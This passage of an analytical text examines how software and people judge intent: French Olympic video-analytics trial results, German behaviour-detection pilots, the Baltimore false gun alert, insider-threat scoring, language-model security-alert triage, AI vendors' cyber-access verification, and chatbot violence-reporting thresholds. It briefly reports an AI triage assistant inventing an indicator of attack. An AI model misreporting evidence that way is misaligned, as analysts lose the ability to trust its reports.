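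Better records would solve much of this for stolen cars, but not for intentions. A man who turns round and leaves the station when a guard approaches may have abandoned an attack, or he may have remembered an errand. If he says nothing and carries nothing suspicious, the guard cannot tell a successful intervention from a false alarm. Suppose staff follow up 1,000 alarms, confirm five attackers, establish that 695 people were harmless and never find out about the other 300. Precision could be anywhere between 0.5% and 30.5%, and collecting more alarms of the same kind would not narrow the range. It would also be impossible to check whether the scores were calibrated, so the managers would not know whom the 2% rule applied to.

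Network analysts face a milder form of this. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then studied the views of 21 in more depth. Most of the supposed false positives were "benign triggers", meaning the software had correctly detected something that turned out to be legitimate. If an alert reports that an employee copied 5,000 files, a manager can say whether the job required it, but not what the employee meant to do with the files afterwards.

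An operator can avoid the difficulty by measuring precision for an event that staff can verify, such as someone entering a closed tunnel. Asking reviewers whether each flagged person looked hostile is a poor substitute because reviewers and software can make the same mistake.

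## What happened when behaviour-detecting cameras were used

During a national trial built around the 2024 Paris Olympics, software alerted a video operator at a French railway company that someone had entered a tunnel closed to the public. The operator checked the live picture and called a security team, who wrote an official report of the offence. This was the only such report the company wrote as a result of an alert during the trial, although the four organisations taking part received tens of thousands of alerts between them.

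### The French trial

The law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse camera images in real time at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. One reason for wanting the software was a shortage of people to watch the screens. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators.

A decree listed the eight events that the software could report:

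- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- an intrusion into a closed zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- overcrowding
- a fire.

The law banned facial recognition, and nobody could take a decision about an individual on the strength of an alert alone.

Besides SNCF, the users were the Paris police, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. According to the Senate's review of the trial, *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), they ran the software 47 times at about 30 events, with some 800 cameras in about 70 places. The whole trial cost about €0.9 million. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the other three used software from Wintics.

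The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), has the most detailed results. The figures below cover the Olympics for RATP and SNCF, and the Paralympics for the police.

| Event | User | Alerts | False alerts | Alerts relevant to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| Overcrowding | RATP | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
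| Overcrowding | Paris police | 401 | 42 (10%) | not given |
| Wrong-way movement | Paris police | 21 | 0 | not given |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| Fire | Paris police | 7 | 3 (43%) | not given |
| Crowd movement | Paris police | 2 | 0 | not given |

The RATP and SNCF figures in the last column can't be compared directly, because RATP counted alerts that its operators passed to the command post, while SNCF counted objects that were worth checking. The police found 55 of their 431 alerts useful but did not break that number down by event.

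### Where a person is, and what it means

The software did best when staff could define an event by position or number. To detect intrusions, staff drew a zone on the camera picture, and the software reported anyone inside it, whatever they were doing. SNCF's results across six events resembled RATP's, and about a quarter of SNCF's 893 intrusion alerts were false.

Many of those errors occurred because the camera image is flat. The head and shoulders of someone standing on a platform could overlap the track on screen, and the software then reported a person on the track. Staff could reduce such errors by redrawing the zone. Animals, insects, shadows, reflections and branches moving in the wind caused other errors.

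Alerts about overcrowding were also mostly correct, although staff had made the task easier by setting high thresholds. Typically, an alert required more than 10 people at a density above five per square metre.

Abandoned objects were much harder to detect, because the software had to determine whether the owner had left. It can miss an owner who is sitting just outside the picture or wearing clothes the colour of the floor. If the owner has left but a stranger stops beside the bag, the software may treat the bag as attended, because it cannot tell people apart. It was usually right about luggage when the surrounding area was empty, but station areas are rarely empty during the Olympics.

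Of SNCF's 270 alerts about unattended objects, SNCF considered only 21 relevant. Another 81 correctly reported unattended objects, but these were cleaning equipment. The remaining 168 were false, including 94 caused by station furniture and 35 by things like puddles and reflections. The software also sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects.

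Fall detection failed before anyone could test it properly. The Paris police dropped it during the set-up phase because the software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size. The program in Cannes once flagged the pavement as a fallen person. Even software that recognised bodies perfectly would still have to tell whether someone had fallen or had chosen to lie down.

There were too few alerts for crowd movements to judge how well the software detects them. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received none during the Olympics. SNCF received two and noted that the software could mistake people walking calmly in the same direction for a crowd movement. The police's two alerts were both correct, but that is too few to show that the software is reliable.

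The programs also made mistakes when they didn't have to interpret behaviour. They confused fires with car headlights, flashing police lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset. The programs can only detect an event reliably if it looks distinctive and is easy to define.

Only Cannes tried to detect weapons. During the film festival, the software raised false alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some guns that police officers wore close to the body. With lower cameras and better settings, it later detected soldiers' rifles at the Christmas market, as well as toy pistols. Only one alert in Cannes led officers to go and check, and it was for a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

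### Correct alerts that nobody needed

At the festival, the poorly adjusted system raised 37,194 alerts over 12 days, or about two a minute, day and night, for the single officer on duty. Officers processed 25,639 of them and found none that required anyone to go and intervene. Cannes raised the alert threshold for later events, and staff said the results made more sense, though many were still wrong.

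Even correct alerts were often useless. During the Olympics, 1,569 of the 2,085 alerts from RATP's software were correct, a precision of 75%, but operators passed only 14 of the 2,085 (0.7%) to the command post. Some of the others were correct detections of harmless events, such as maintenance workers in a closed zone. The Comité d'évaluation calls these operational false positives, and they are equivalent to network analysts' benign triggers.

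The 0.7% figure makes the software look worse than it was, because on-site staff were already handling many situations. Extra police and security teams worked in the stations during the Games. At one stadium, a camera covered a side entrance that police were already guarding.

Very little is known about what the software missed. Measuring this would have required someone to watch all the footage or stage events for the cameras. The committee repeatedly asked users to carry out sample checks, but they seldom did. One check took place at Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing site, where the software had detected two police patrols entering a closed zone. At the committee's request, the police confirmed that no other patrol had been there that day. This result is encouraging, but it is based on only two cases.

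SNCF also investigated why overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 had produced no alert. None of the cameras set up to detect overcrowding had a view of it. The software therefore had not misjudged the scene, but travellers were left as unprotected as if it had.

### Two readings of the same results

The committee concluded that the software had limited but real practical value. The Paris police carried out only one intervention that they would not otherwise have made, and SNCF carried out seven. Most concerned intrusions.

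The evidence of a real benefit comes from places where few people were on hand. Vaires-sur-Marne includes a large uninhabited island with no permanent patrols, where cyclists or drones could quickly check an alert. SNCF chose stations where its teams could not cover every area, but avoided those where nobody could arrive in time to help. RATP halved its response time after an alert. An intrusion detector is therefore useful in places that nobody is already watching, provided someone can get there in time.

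All four users wanted to keep the technology or at least continue the trial, and staff at RATP and SNCF were especially positive. A police employee was less enthusiastic and told the committee that the technology was perhaps the future, but not the present. Dumont and de La Gontrie found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial. Their verdict is fair for overcrowding and crowd movements, which the trial barely tested, but generous for fall detection, which the police gave up on.

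Civil-liberties groups objected to the technology itself, so better results would not have satisfied them. The Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023), a coalition of French rights groups, asked the Constitutional Council to strike down the article of law allowing what it called a technology of mass surveillance. The evaluation committee judged that the trial did not infringe civil liberties in its design or its use. But it also recorded requests that help explain the objection. RATP staff wanted to extend the software to detecting fights and tracking individuals without biometrics, and one employee wanted it to find unlicensed street vendors.

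### From the 2024 Games to those of 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the trial with an amendment to a bill on transport security. In April 2025, three weeks after the trial had expired, the Constitutional Council ruled that the amendment had no connection with the original bill, a decision cited by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025).

The government then used its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps to renew the trial on the same terms until 31 December 2027, according to *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* (Riotton, 2025). Riotton, who examined the bill's security provisions for the National Assembly, explains that the trial ends before the Games in February 2030 because the constitution allows experimental laws only for a limited time. She wanted trials in the Alps themselves, where some competitions cover vast open areas.

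The Senate also changed the bill to let other municipal employees see alerts under the supervision of a municipal police officer. This addressed a complaint from Cannes, which had to keep police officers at the screens when it wanted them on the street. Opponents argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) that private companies write the algorithms without any real public control, and that some towns were already using such software illegally.

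An amendment to a later public-order bill, known as RIPOST, sought to restore an article that would move the trial's final year from 2027 to 2030, according to the text published by the Assemblée nationale. Parliament adopted the bill on 21 July 2026 after dropping a handful of measures, according to RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants... Le Parlement adopte définitivement* (2026). The Constitutional Council then upheld almost all of it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the main measures adopted, so some form of the extension appears to have survived.

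### Hugs in Mannheim and Hamburg

Hitting, kicking and strangling are harder to detect than intrusions. Police in Mannheim have been testing Fraunhofer software for this task since 2018, which represents people as stick figures. At first, so many movements triggered it that officers switched it off, its project leader, Markus Müller, told AlgorithmWatch (*In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*). Later, it misclassified hugs as strangling.

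Müller replied that this was not necessarily a problem, because a stranger might hug someone from behind against their will, and the police should take a look. Some hugs are assaults, but by his reasoning almost no alert about a hug could count as an error. The software's task would also change from detecting strangling to detecting any embrace that might be unwelcome, and a stick figure does not show whether an embrace is unwelcome.

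In *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes*, the state legislators Mayr, Sturm and colleagues (2025) asked the interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg how the camera project was going. The ministry replied that 40 cameras were connected and that progress was consistently positive, but it gave no error rates. Officers still watched the ordinary video feeds, alongside a "black monitor" that showed a picture only after the software had detected something. Police officers regularly acted out scripted attacks to provide training material.

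The ministry extended the project to the end of 2026 to make the software ready for the market. A final evaluation is therefore very unlikely to appear before 2027.

Hamburg has published slightly more. Its police tried the same software for three months on the Hansaplatz, a square with a high crime rate. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73* (2026) records how two experts described the results on 1 June 2026 to a committee of Berlin's parliament, which was considering similar plans. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology, counted one suspected crime, 11 incidents relevant to the police and more than 1,000 alerts with no criminal relevance. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, said 11 of 1,400 alerts were relevant.

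On either count, about 1% of the alerts mattered. Knopp added that the Hamburg police themselves did not consider the numbers particularly valid. Neither count includes attacks that the software missed.

Only 1% of the alerts were correct, but 1,400 alerts in three months is about 15 a day, which one officer could easily check. The false alerts may matter more to people on the square than to the police. Officers told Knopp's team that the software had reacted to hugs, children kicking footballs, people with pushchairs and people lying down, who on the Hansaplatz are often homeless. Even dangling one's legs from a seat seemed to trigger an alert.

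### The argument in Berlin

Marx told the committee that the real task was to recognise meaning and intention, and that nobody could install a sensor for aggression or criminal intent. A camera can't distinguish someone fleeing from someone running for a bus. Müller, who also spoke at the hearing, partly agreed. He said he didn't know what an "abnormal" movement was and doubted that anyone could define it. His software looks only for the three kinds of attack, so it would not flag a man walking through a pedestrian zone with a rifle at the ready.

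This narrow aim addresses Marx's point about people running for buses, but not his point about hugs. Kicking a ball and kicking a person involve similar leg movements, and whether a kick is an attack depends largely on what the foot hits.

Müller also compared the software to someone who rings the emergency number, since callers are often wrong too and the police decide whether to send a patrol. He hoped officers could arrive within a minute or two, before a fight became a killing, but did not promise to prevent the first blow. Marx objected that people tend to trust a machine's suggestion, which is known as automation bias. Müller denied that this happened in Mannheim, saying officers would soon tire of being sent to places where nothing was going on. Knopp thought officers might be sceptical of software they knew to be unreliable, but become less sceptical as it improved.

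For a busy square such as Alexanderplatz, Marx assumed 100,000 passers-by a day, between 100 and 1,000 real incidents, and a target of three correct alerts out of four. If the software judged each person once and caught every incident, 100 incidents would allow only 33 false alerts a day, or one for every 3,000 harmless people. With 1,000 incidents, the limit would be about one in 300. Even 100 incidents a day seems high for physical attacks on one square, so the real limit would probably be stricter.

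Burkard Dregger, a Christian Democrat who supported the cameras, cited a demonstration of the software he had watched in Stuttgart, in which a man ran through a crowd with a machete and officers disarmed him within 60 seconds. As Marx pointed out, the scene was staged. It showed that the software could recognise a large knife in an open display of violence, with officers already on the square.

Barbara Slowik Meisel, Berlin's police president, argued that crime had fallen wherever German cities had installed cameras, but acknowledged that cameras are never the only measure. A fall in crime after a city installs cameras also would not show how much the behaviour-detecting software had contributed.

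Her other argument, about staffing, was stronger. Nearly 600 Berlin officers were guarding buildings such as embassies, and she saw few ways other than technology to free them for other work. Vasili Franco of the Greens, who had called the hearing together with the Left party, opposed behaviour analysis in public squares but accepted that technology might well detect someone breaking into an embassy or defacing its façade. The two sides were close on this point, and the French results support them. Break-ins and defacement are easy to define, and a guard can check them at a glance.

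Berlin plans to test behaviour analysis at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square, and the guarding of buildings at the city hall, the interior department and the Jewish Museum. The law forbids software from triggering police measures automatically. Officers will have to record why they did or did not send a patrol after each alert, which could give Berlin the data that Hamburg lacked.

### Raised arms at Willesden Green

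Transport for London ran a broader test at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. According to documents it released to the magazine *WIRED* under freedom of information law, the software issued more than 44,000 alerts, about 26,000 of them for fare evasion. Staff received about 19,000 of all the alerts in real time. The software sometimes reported children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as fare dodgers, although it had correctly detected two people passing through a gate together.

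The developers had too few examples of aggression to train a detector, so they used raised arms, which are easy to see, as a sign of it. People also raise their arms to wave to a friend or to surrender, so a detector could find every raised arm in the station and still identify aggression poorly. The number of alerts does not show how many of them were right.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

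In October 2025, armed police confronted 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because software had mistaken the way he was handling an empty crisp packet for a sign of a gun. Allen recalled about eight police cars arriving and officers getting out with their guns pointed at him, according to WMAR's *BCPS AI cleared of bias after chips bag triggers gun alert*. The people responsible for checking the alert had cancelled it before the police confronted him.

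The school system used Omnilert, a program that looks for weapons in camera footage. The official timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) separates what the software got wrong from what people did afterwards:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sent an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a county police official reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police station because it was after school hours.
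- 7:23: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The recognition error took place in the first minute. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software had treated the student's hand movement, not the packet, as a threat, The Banner reported. Something similar had happened in Cannes when people scratched their noses. The inspector general found no sign of racial bias, which the family of Allen, who is Black, had suspected. A single incident could not show whether the software makes such errors more often with Black students.

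Human reviewers then corrected the error within about two minutes. Communication failed 11 minutes later. Under the school system's rules, a cancelled alert leads to no further action, and other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only for information. But someone who had seen the alert could still make a phone call about it after it was cancelled in the software.

The alert also sounded more certain as people passed it on. The software had sent a request for review, but the officers received a report of a person with a weapon. Their footage shows them doubting the alert once they were there, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, but they had already drawn their guns. The police defended their response, which is easier to justify from what the officers had heard than from what the reviewers knew.

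The inspector general called for more training, and school officials agreed that staff needed it. The Banner reported that Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, spoke of "multiple failure points" when something goes badly wrong. Training may help, but a compulsory call like the one Roseville's dispatchers make would be more dependable. The police would have learned from a call to the people who reviewed the Omnilert alert that it had been cancelled 11 minutes before the principal reported it.

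## Judging intent from computer activity and conversations

Recognition errors like the one that brought armed police to Kenwood High School are less likely with computer records. A log lists which files an employee opened and when, and a conversation with a chatbot may contain a plan in the person's own words. But an employer still has to work out why the employee wanted the files, and an AI company whether the user meant what they wrote.

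### How software scores an employee's day

An insider threat is someone who misuses access they need for their job, for example by copying confidential files before leaving. Detection software puts each person's logins, website visits and file transfers in chronological order. Like the anomaly detectors for video, it then scores how unusual they are.

Companies rarely publish logs of their employees' computer activity, so many researchers use CERT, a set of simulated records from Carnegie Mellon University. One version, described in *Insight-LLM* (2025), covers 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities. Experts added 7,316 abnormal activities by 70 of the employees, or about one in every 4,500 activities.

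The system in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) learns normal behaviour from records that contain no misuse. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) instead compares employees with their own past, so someone who always works nights should not look suspicious for it. A language model receives 10 events, along with the most similar earlier stretches of the same person's activity, and looks for new destinations, changed sequences and unusual timing.

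Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined detectors that turn each employee's day into text. A language model first trains on the days of employees with no recorded misuse. It then goes through a new day one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the day's score measures how badly it predicted them:

score = average of −ln P(token, given everything before it)

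A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one it gave 0.001 contributes 6.9. A day with nine tokens of the first kind and one of the second averages 1.31. A day with 99 of the first kind and one of the second averages only 0.76, so a single strange action can be hard to detect on a busy day.

The text in these tests also included the employee's place in the organisation and a simulated personality profile. Part of the score therefore measured how predictable the person's profile was rather than what they did that day. Angdembay compared each insider's days of misuse with the same person's normal days. The day of misuse scored higher in 68% of comparisons when the score covered all the text, and in 85% when it covered only behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. The usual test barely measures this ability to tell one person's days apart, because more than 99% of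 its comparisons are between different people's days.

The detector's scores still depended on the employee's profile, even though the profile itself was not scored. When Angdembay paired a day's activity with another employee's profile, the model predicted the same actions less well. This can be reasonable, since an accountant and an engineer should open different files, but it means two people can do the same thing and get different scores.

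*OrgForge-IT* (2026) gives 0.89 as the best reported F1 on one version of CERT. That score is high, but the misuse in CERT is scripted, and real employees may have reasons for unusual behaviour that the simulation omits.

### A large download at night

Suppose an engineer who normally opens about 40 files a day, during office hours, downloads 3,000 design files at 11.40 p.m. Any of the detectors above might reasonably flag this. She may have a tender due in the morning, or she may have resigned and be preparing a handover. Somebody else may be using her password, or she may be stealing the designs for a competitor. The log entry is the same in all four cases, so an investigator needs other evidence to determine which one occurred.

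| Further evidence | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Whether she usually uses this device and location, and whether she says she was logged in | A stolen account from her own activity |
| Whether the files belong to a project that is due the next day | A deadline from the other explanations |
| Whether she has resigned, and whether her manager asked for a handover | An agreed handover from unexplained copying |
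| Where the files went, and whether she had permission to send them there | Ordinary work from possible theft |

Each check helps distinguish only some of the explanations. Suppose that of 1,000 such downloads, 980 are for deadlines or handovers, 15 involve stolen accounts and five are thefts by employees. If intruders use an unfamiliar device 80% of the time and employees 5% of the time, an unfamiliar device raises the probability of a stolen account from 1.5% to about 20%. It doesn't help distinguish a dishonest employee from one with a deadline, because both use their own accounts.

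The destination of the files is better evidence of theft, but people also send work to personal storage to finish at home. Resignation is ambiguous too, because someone who takes copies of her own old designs to a new job may sincerely believe she is entitled to them, though her employer may disagree.

CERT's guidance, as Angdembay describes it, separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it, and stresses confidentiality. The distinction matters because locking an engineer's account at once would stop an intruder but could make her miss a deadline if she was working honestly. A phone call to her might establish within a minute whether she was at the keyboard.

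### Language models that sort security alerts

Companies increasingly want language models to do the first review of security alerts, dismissing each one or passing it to an analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of them related to an attack. The model received one alert at a time and had to decide what to look up in the network's records before reaching a verdict.

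Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising the work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In the best, which was also the simplest, the model made a few searches and answered in one pass. It still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

Many mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result is weak evidence that an alert is harmless, because a search of the wrong hour or the wrong machine also returns nothing. Asking the model to review its own work led to more mistakes. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

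The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict on each alert and another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third agent decides, and may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or if the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

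That improvement is large, but the test was probably too easy. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attacks with no false alarms, slightly more than the 218 AIDA caught. Nobody could have known to write that program in advance, but it shows how little the alerts varied. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts.

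*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested another agent on 794 cases and set its results beside typical figures for analysts.

| | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts wrongly escalated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, best of five approaches | 40.4% | about 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with AIDA | 3.1% | about 1% |
| Agent in *SIR-Bench* | 2.9% | 26.6% |
| Typical analysts, according to *SIR-Bench* | 10–15% | 20–30% |

The analysts' figures come from operational data on people working under time pressure with incomplete information. The analysts and the agent judged different cases, so the table does not show that the agent would outperform them. It does show how much the choice of threshold matters. GPT-4.1's best approach escalated only one harmless alert but dismissed 91 attacks, a balance that hardly any company would choose. Because attacks are so rare in real networks, as Axelsson stressed, false alarms could far outnumber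 them even at AIDA's rate of 1%.

Models did better when researchers chose the evidence for them. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, a study by Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models prepared recordings to analyse. GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96. In a second set of 35, both models caught four of the five attacks, but five attacks are too few to establish a detection rate. These models are newer than GPT-4.1, which may partly explain their better results, but they also didn't have to decide where to look, which is a large part of an analyst's job.

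*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing AI with people. It studied a university's security centre, where most of the analysts were students, for fourteen months. The AI's verdict matched the analyst's on 72 tickets and conflicted on seven. In all seven, the AI called the activity malicious and the analyst called it benign. The AI was clearly wrong in at least one of these cases, and it also reported an indicator of attack that it had made up. Matching verdicts may still be wrong, since the AI and the analyst could have missed the same attack.

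Microsoft's own randomised trial reported larger benefits. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) found that analysts using the company's agent caught up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Random assignment makes the comparison stronger than most, but Microsoft sells the agent. Bono also found that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts, but an attack is more likely to slip through when they approve a mistaken "harmless" one. The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) similarly worried that relying too much on language models would replace false alarms with missed attacks.

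### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to check whether a website lets one customer open another's records, and to prove it. A defender needs the answer to fix the flaw and the proof to show that it is real and urgent, but an attacker needs both as well. Escape, a security company that takes part in the access programmes described below, makes this point about its own work.

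An attacker is about as likely as a defender to make the request, so under inverse planning, reading it more closely hardly changes the probability that the user is an attacker. A model that struggles to identify even a cooperative user's unstated goal is less likely still to tell the two apart. Blocking all such requests would stop defenders from finding flaws before attackers do, while allowing them all would help attackers. AI companies have therefore started to ask who the user is.

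Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access to Claude, the company's model:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as professional certifications or earlier security work.
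- **Specialized Access** covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Some activities remain off limits at every level, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. In-house testing teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. Many tests would be crimes without that approval, and the request alone does not show whether it was given.

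OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with levels named Blue and Red. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The key is needed as well as the identity check because a criminal who stole a verified researcher's account would otherwise get the researcher's access.

These checks burden honest users. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data. It limits individuals to the lowest level, and says high demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access beyond the two-week target. Daybreak is not available in every region. If OpenAI rejects an applicant, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some people's access because of its own technical error and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. Both companies warn that their safeguards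 may still block legitimate work by approved users.

Verification makes it less likely that someone with access is an attacker, and makes misuse easier to trace, but it cannot show what a verified person will do with a flaw once they know about it. It is hardest on capable researchers who work alone or live in countries where getting verified is difficult, though their requests may be no more dangerous than anyone else's.

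### When a conversation suggests violence

People write about violence to chatbots for many reasons, such as working on a novel, asking about the news or venting anger at an employer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for the few who may be planning an attack. Automated systems first flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because the software may detect a warning sign without showing what the person meant.

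Reviewers can dismiss the case, send it for deeper investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Applying this threshold requires judging both whether the person intends harm and whether they will act soon, and a conversation may offer good evidence of their intent but none of when they will act.

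In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to police, cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reported that five of the victims were pupils.

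OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had decided against telling the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees had reviewed the posts, which described scenarios of gun violence.

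The software had flagged the account and people had reviewed it, but they made no report, either because of where the threshold for reporting was set or because of how the reviewers interpreted it. The ban also did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. She said the company would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement knowing how the case had ended. The letter also says that work on the criteria had begun several months earlier. If the new criteria were already in force before the attack, a review of old bans might have identified the account again.

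Outsiders still cannot properly judge what the reviewers saw. In September 2026, *Mother Jones* published an account of what it says were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but the magazine does not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press. The Canadian government said the account raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). British Columbia is suing the company in California, alleging that it failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

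### Silence and mistaken reports

Eight deaths are a strong argument for reporting more people, and Van Dort argues for a legal framework on reporting serious threats. However, according to an article on michaelgeist.ca (2026), making chatbot companies legally responsible for reporting what users write in private also creates risks. A mistaken report can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction. If they expect to be reported, people frightened by their own violent thoughts may also stop discussing them, including with a chatbot that might have encouraged them to get help.

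The cost rule for alarms at a station can make the disagreement more precise. It assumed that an alarm always prevents the attack, but police may visit someone and find no grounds to act. If a report prevents an attack with probability e, reporting is the better choice when

q > C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN)

where q is again the probability of an attack, and C_FP and C_FN are the harms of a mistaken report and of an attack. Suppose that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken report, and that police would prevent one attack in five. The cut-off is then 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%, and near it 200 of every 201 reports would concern people who were never going to attack anyone. "Imminent and credible" suggests a much higher probability.

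People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about how much harm a police visit does, how often it prevents an attack, and whether anyone can distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 0.05% risk by reading a conversation. The last question seems the most serious, because reviewers have few real attackers to learn from. Police may be able to combine a weak warning with other information, such as whether the person owns a gun. That favours a lower threshold if officers check their records before visiting anyone.

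OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), it also did not break the figure down. We cannot tell from the number alone whether OpenAI now reports too many people or too few.

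Anthropic also reports users. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Prosecutors took her words seriously, but the charge doesn't show that she would have acted on them. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such referrals within six weeks and criticises Anthropic for publishing no threshold for either.

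Companies can also respond in ways that do less harm if they are wrong. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI told parents with linked accounts in July 2026 that it would notify them if their teenager broke its rules on violence. OpenAI also plans to make ChatGPT more cautious with information open to misuse when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. A more cautious answer does little harm to an innocent user, so the company can justify it on much weaker evidence than a call to the police. But it also offers less protection, because nobody near the user learns of the danger.

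According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027. To help settle where the threshold for referring users to police should be, the report would have to include what police found when they followed up OpenAI's referrals, and how many people later committed violence after OpenAI had reviewed them but not referred them.

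## Explaining a decision by the inputs that drove it

Anyone who acts on an alarm, or gets stopped because of one, will want to know what set it off. Feature attribution explains the alarm by giving each input, or feature, a share of the software's score. The features might be facts about a person, such as what they carried, or the pixels and frames of a video. An attribution is faithful if the features it highlights did produce the score, even if the alarm was false.

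### Dividing an alarm score between two features

Suppose a station's software gives each person a score from 0 to 100 based only on whether they spend a long time near a staff door and whether they carry a large bag.

| | Short time near the door | Long time near the door |
|---|---|---|
| No large bag | 10 | 30 |
| Large bag | 20 | 80 |

A man with a large bag who has stood there for a long time scores 80, which is 70 more than someone with neither feature. The bag's share of those 70 points depends on the order in which we add the features. It adds 10 points if we add it first, but 50 if we add it after the long wait. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over all possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a formula that amounts to this:

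φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

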